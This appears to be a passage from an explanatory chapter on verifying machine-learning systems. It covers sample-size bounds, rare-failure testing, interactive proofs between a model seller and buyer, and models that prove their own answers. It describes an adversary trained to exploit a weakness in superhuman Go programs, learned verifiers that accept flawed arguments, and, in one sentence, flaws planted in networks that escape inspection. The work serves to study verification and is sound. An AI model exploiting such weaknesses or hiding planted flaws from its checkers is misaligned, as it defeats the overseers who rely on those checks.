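Even a complete record of failures would be hard to interpret. If a search finds no formula, there may be no short law, the law may need an operation the program lacks, or the data may leave out a variable. Davies and colleagues likewise note that, in the first stage of their method, a network that predicts no better than chance does not show that two quantities are unrelated, because the relationship may be too complicated for that network to learn.

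## Testing a learned rule on examples

If nobody can write a rule for a task beforehand or extract one from a network afterwards, labelled examples may be the task's only definition. A file of emails marked "urgent" or "not urgent" gives the right answers only for those emails. People can still use the file to draw some firm conclusions about a network, provided future emails resemble the ones in it.

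### How many examples an accuracy figure needs

Let p be a network's true accuracy, meaning the chance that it agrees with the label on a new example from some input distribution. Someone tests it on n examples drawn independently from that distribution and measures an accuracy of q. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a misleading measurement:

chance that q and p differ by t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

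For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be 0.05:

2e^(−0.0002n) = 0.05, so n = ln(40) ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4.

A test on 18,445 examples is therefore enough. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so the same test works for a network with 300 units and for one with billions of weights. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point raises the number of examples needed to 1,844,440.

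The inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. The usual bell-curve approximation requires 9,604 examples in the worst case, when the network is right half the time, and only about 1,825 when its accuracy is near 95%.

The examples must also be new. Suppose a team tries 1,000 networks on one test set and keeps the best. Some networks will score well partly by luck, so the team is selecting for luck as well as accuracy. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can allow each network only a thousandth of that risk, which raises the requirement to 52,984 examples. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, so a correct answer is counted as an error when the label is wrong, as happened with one of Korot and colleagues' retinal photographs.

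### Failures too rare to see

A margin of one point is far too wide for a system that should almost never fail. A long run with no failures at all gives a tighter limit. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when p is 10⁻⁹:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) × 10⁹ ≈ 3.0 billion.

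Running three billion trials at one per second would take 95 years. A car's camera taking 30 pictures a second would produce that many in a little over three years, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent trials. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 billion. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the new weights compute a different function.

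A system that meets the target may also fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in ten billion, a tenth of the target, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three billion trials. Where there is a written rule, a proof can avoid these problems, as it did for the card-number network.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. More examples from the same source cannot confirm this. For example, a million more bright pictures would not have revealed how badly TaxiNet does in the dark.

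The assumption that inputs in use will be like those in testing is least reasonable when someone chooses inputs to make the program fail. Suppose a game-playing program has a weakness that comes up in one of every 100 million ordinary games. A million test games have a 99% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knows about it may be able to bring it up in every game.

### Superhuman Go programs that people can beat

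This has happened in Go. KataGo, an open-source program, plays better than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit it. This opponent could win even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. A member of the research team then learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

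KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the results of training new adversaries against the improved versions.

| KataGo version | Search visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The later figure is lower than the original adversary's win rate against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably made attacks harder. The weakness remained, however, and both versions lost more than half their games to an opponent that exploited it. The positions involved are easy for a person to play correctly.

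Go has exact rules for deciding who has won, so missing labels did not cause the problem. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were also genuine, but they only measured its strength in the kinds of games those opponents play, and the adversary played a different kind of game.

Someone may also have planted a flaw in a network, and cryptographic results show that some hidden flaws can escape every efficient inspection.

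### Checking a rule that someone else learned

Testing also leaves open whether a better rule exists. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a company that offers a model for $1 million and says it is 80% accurate. The buyer can check that figure with 18,445 examples. But the labels might be so noisy that nobody could do better, or a competent learner might reach 95% with the same data.

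*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how a buyer could check a learned rule without repeating the seller's work. It adapts the *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Here the seller is the prover and the buyer is the verifier, and both can draw labelled examples from the same unknown distribution.

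The two parties first agree on a family H of possible rules. Let L(h) be the share of examples that rule h gets wrong, and let L(H) be the smallest share that any rule in the family can achieve. The buyer wants a rule with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with high probability. A dishonest one must almost always fail to sell a worse rule, even with unlimited computing power.

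A proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not be enough, because the program could have run correctly on unrepresentative data or got stuck on a poor solution. If the buyer already knew that some rule in the family makes no errors, L(H) would be 0 and an ordinary test would be enough. Otherwise L(H) is hard to establish, because it depends on every rule in the family and the buyer has seen only one.

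### A certificate that no rule does much better

Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest protocol is for rules with a single threshold. For example, a blood test might give a score from 0 to 100, with rules of the form "ill if the score is at least t". The seller proposes t = 50, which gets 10% of patients wrong because 6% are ill with scores below 50 and 4% are healthy with scores of 50 or more.

1. The seller sends the threshold, the error rate of 10% and two cut-offs, 47 and 48.
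2. The seller claims that 5% of all patients are ill with a score below 47, and that another 5% are healthy with a score of 48 or more.
3. The buyer estimates all three percentages from newly drawn labelled examples.
4. The buyer accepts the rule if the estimates are close enough to the claims, and rejects it otherwise.

The buyer can use the two cut-offs to find a minimum error rate for every possible threshold by estimating two percentages. A threshold of 47 or more misses all the ill patients below 47, and a threshold of 48 or less wrongly flags all the healthy patients at 48 or above. Every threshold does at least one of these, so every threshold gets at least 5% of patients wrong.

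By Hoeffding's inequality, 23,938 examples are enough to put all three estimates within one percentage point of the true values with 95% confidence. If the estimates match the claims exactly, the proposed rule has an error rate of at most 11%, and the best possible rule has an error rate of at least 4%.

Even when the seller's rule is the best in the family, the protocol's cut-offs may prove only that every rule in the family makes at least half as many errors as the seller's. The buyer can therefore rule out that the seller's rule is much worse than the best one, but cannot confirm that 50 is the best threshold.

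### When checking needs fewer examples than learning

Checking a single threshold takes about as many examples as learning it, so the buyer gains nothing. Checking takes fewer examples than learning when there are many thresholds. If each of d hospitals needs its own threshold, learning them all takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier needs a number roughly proportional to √d, which is a thousand when d is a million.

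The buyer achieves this by testing whether the whole list of claimed percentages fits the sample, instead of estimating each hospital's percentages separately. The seller provides the list by sending a certificate for every hospital. Repeats make such tests possible. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. If most birthdays fell in a few months, repeats would be more common, and someone could notice this without estimating the frequency of every date.

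For other families, d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family's rules can label in every possible way. If we take one patient from each hospital, we can set the thresholds to produce any combination of "ill" and "healthy", so the VC dimension is again the number of hospitals.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a family of rules for which checking takes about as many examples as learning. Each rule answers "no" on exactly half of the inputs. In the hardest case the correct answer is always "yes", so the best rule is the one whose "no" answers fall on the rarest inputs. To judge a proposed rule, the buyer has to find out which inputs are rare, and this is why checking takes so many examples.

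Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that a verifier using labelled examples alone cannot improve on the square root, since for every family it needs at least a number of examples proportional to √d. To see why, consider d equally common inputs that the family can label in any way. The verifier must tell whether the labels are random on each draw, which makes every rule wrong half the time, or follow a fixed rule, which makes the best rule perfect. It can do this only by drawing the same input more than once and checking whether the labels disagree, and repeats become likely only after about √d draws.

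They also give a protocol that comes close to this limit for rules that answer "yes" inside any of d intervals. The protocol saves the buyer examples, but the honest seller needs more than ordinary learning requires, a number that grows roughly with d².

### Hiding known answers among the questions

The buyer can save much more when labels are expensive but unlabelled inputs are cheap, as with medical images that a specialist has to examine. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that works for any finite family of rules. The buyer removes the labels from a few labelled inputs, shuffles them into a large unlabelled set and asks the seller to label everything. The seller cannot tell which labels the buyer already knows, so the buyer will almost certainly catch a seller who mislabels many of the inputs.

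With ε at 1% and an overall risk of 5%, the buyer needs 2,952 labelled inputs. A seller who mislabels more than one input in 800 then has at most a 2.5% chance of escaping detection. The number of labelled inputs does not depend on d, though the number of unlabelled inputs does. This result does not contradict Mutreja and Shafer's limit, which applies to a buyer who has only labelled examples.

The seller must also prove that the proposed rule is nearly the best one for the completed set of labels. In Gur and colleagues' protocol, the honest seller does this by comparing every rule in the family. The theorem covers networks of limited size, since they are a kind of circuit, but the number of circuits to compare grows exponentially, which makes the protocol impractical for large networks. An earlier version by Goldwasser and colleagues spares the seller this work but requires the buyer to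 search for the best rule.

For narrower families of rules, both sides can be more efficient. Gur and colleagues consider rules that depend on the answers to only k of n yes-or-no questions. When all combinations of answers are equally common, the number of examples the buyer needs grows with k but not with n.

Mutreja and Shafer propose another target that suits practice better. Many training methods aren't guaranteed to find the best rule in a family, so a buyer could ask for a proof that the purchased rule is about as good as one a named method would produce. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) extends this work with a cryptographic technique that replaces a verifier's live questions with computed ones. The buyer still has to check that the rule is good for their own distribution.

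With these protocols, examples can support more than a test score. They can also establish that no rule in a family would do much better than the learned one. But the family may contain no good rule. If its best rule gets 40% of cases wrong, a seller can prove that a 40% error rate is nearly optimal for that family.

### Models that prove individual answers

A buyer with a good model still cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. If a language model scores 90% on algebra tests and answers 42 to a new question, the 90% does not reveal whether this is one of the mistakes. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to give an answer and then convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a short program written by people, who also prove two things about it:

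- For every input, some prover can convince it of the correct answer.
- For every input, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above s, which should be tiny.

The model's quality, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to an input drawn from a particular distribution. The model's accuracy on that distribution is therefore at least β − s.

If the inputs change, β may fall and the model may fail to prove many of its answers. The verifier will still reject wrong answers, because the second property holds for every input. The user may get fewer answers but won't unknowingly receive false ones, whereas a drop in ordinary accuracy can go unnoticed.

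Amit and colleagues tried the idea on a transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Take 252 and 105, whose greatest common divisor is 21. One proof consists of the numbers 5 and −2, because

5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21.

To verify that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 105 and 252, a checker confirms that 5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21 and that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 105 and 252 also divides the left-hand side of that equation, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. The same method cannot prove the wrong answer 7, because adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of 105 and 252 always gives a multiple of 21.

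They give two ways to train such a model. One teaches the model to reproduce records of exchanges in which the verifier accepted. The other lets the model produce its own answers and proofs and adjusts the weights only after the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and the first can be used to train one.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now common in training language models, as an implementation of their second method. The guarantee does not carry over automatically, because a checker that only scores answers during training cannot catch wrong answers afterward.

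Interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle using memory that grows moderately with the size of the question. But proving that a verifier rejects wrong answers requires a definition of the correct answer, and nobody can supply one for the dog picture or the urgent email.

Some researchers therefore train the verifier too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers that question more powerful models, including on whether code is correct. A learned verifier can cover more tasks, but it comes without a proof that it is reliable. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model acting as verifier may reject sound arguments or accept flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its competence. The paper measures whether the exchange with the verifier separates reliable answers from unreliable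 ones, and does not claim formal guarantees.

Human verifiers have a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges that its authors' earlier guarantees for people questioning a language model assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds of questions. Adding a second verifier to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second must also be checked. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that a verifier that checks itself could contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. Amit and colleagues end the chain of verifiers with a program short enough for people to analyse.

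### What Rice's theorem rules out

The computability argument for a total limit on verification, which Alfonseca and colleagues applied to superintelligent systems, does not depend on examples. As CSER explains, it goes back to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

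The theorem does not apply to one particular program, such as an ordinary trained network, that performs a limited number of operations on each input. A network that takes two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so someone can run them all, but one that takes five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to run. The obstacle there is the amount of computation, as it is with the NP-completeness of network verification, and a good method can sometimes get around it, as verifiers did for the aircraft networks.

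Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs. This is somewhat plausible for AI agents that write and execute their own code. CSER replies that designers could build a system that does not run arbitrary programs. Designers could also set a time limit. If every program must stop within a million steps, running it for that long shows what it does on a given input.

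Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use related ideas to prove a narrower result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) under strict definitions of all three terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people accept that it is safe. It is an *AGI* only if it has some chance of solving every problem instance that a person can provably solve.

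In the simplest case, let A be a system that checks whether programs always stop, and suppose that A always either answers or declines to answer. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. A safe system cannot answer that G always stops, because G would then run forever. G therefore does stop, and anyone who accepts that A is safe can prove this in a few lines. A has failed on a problem that a person can solve, so it is not an AGI under this definition.

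The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on whether people can verify learned solutions. A system can still be both safe and trusted, which is what someone verifying it wants to establish, but it must then decline to answer about some specially constructed programs. A different checker could judge G correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan note that real systems may rely on looser, more practical meanings of safety and trust. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.
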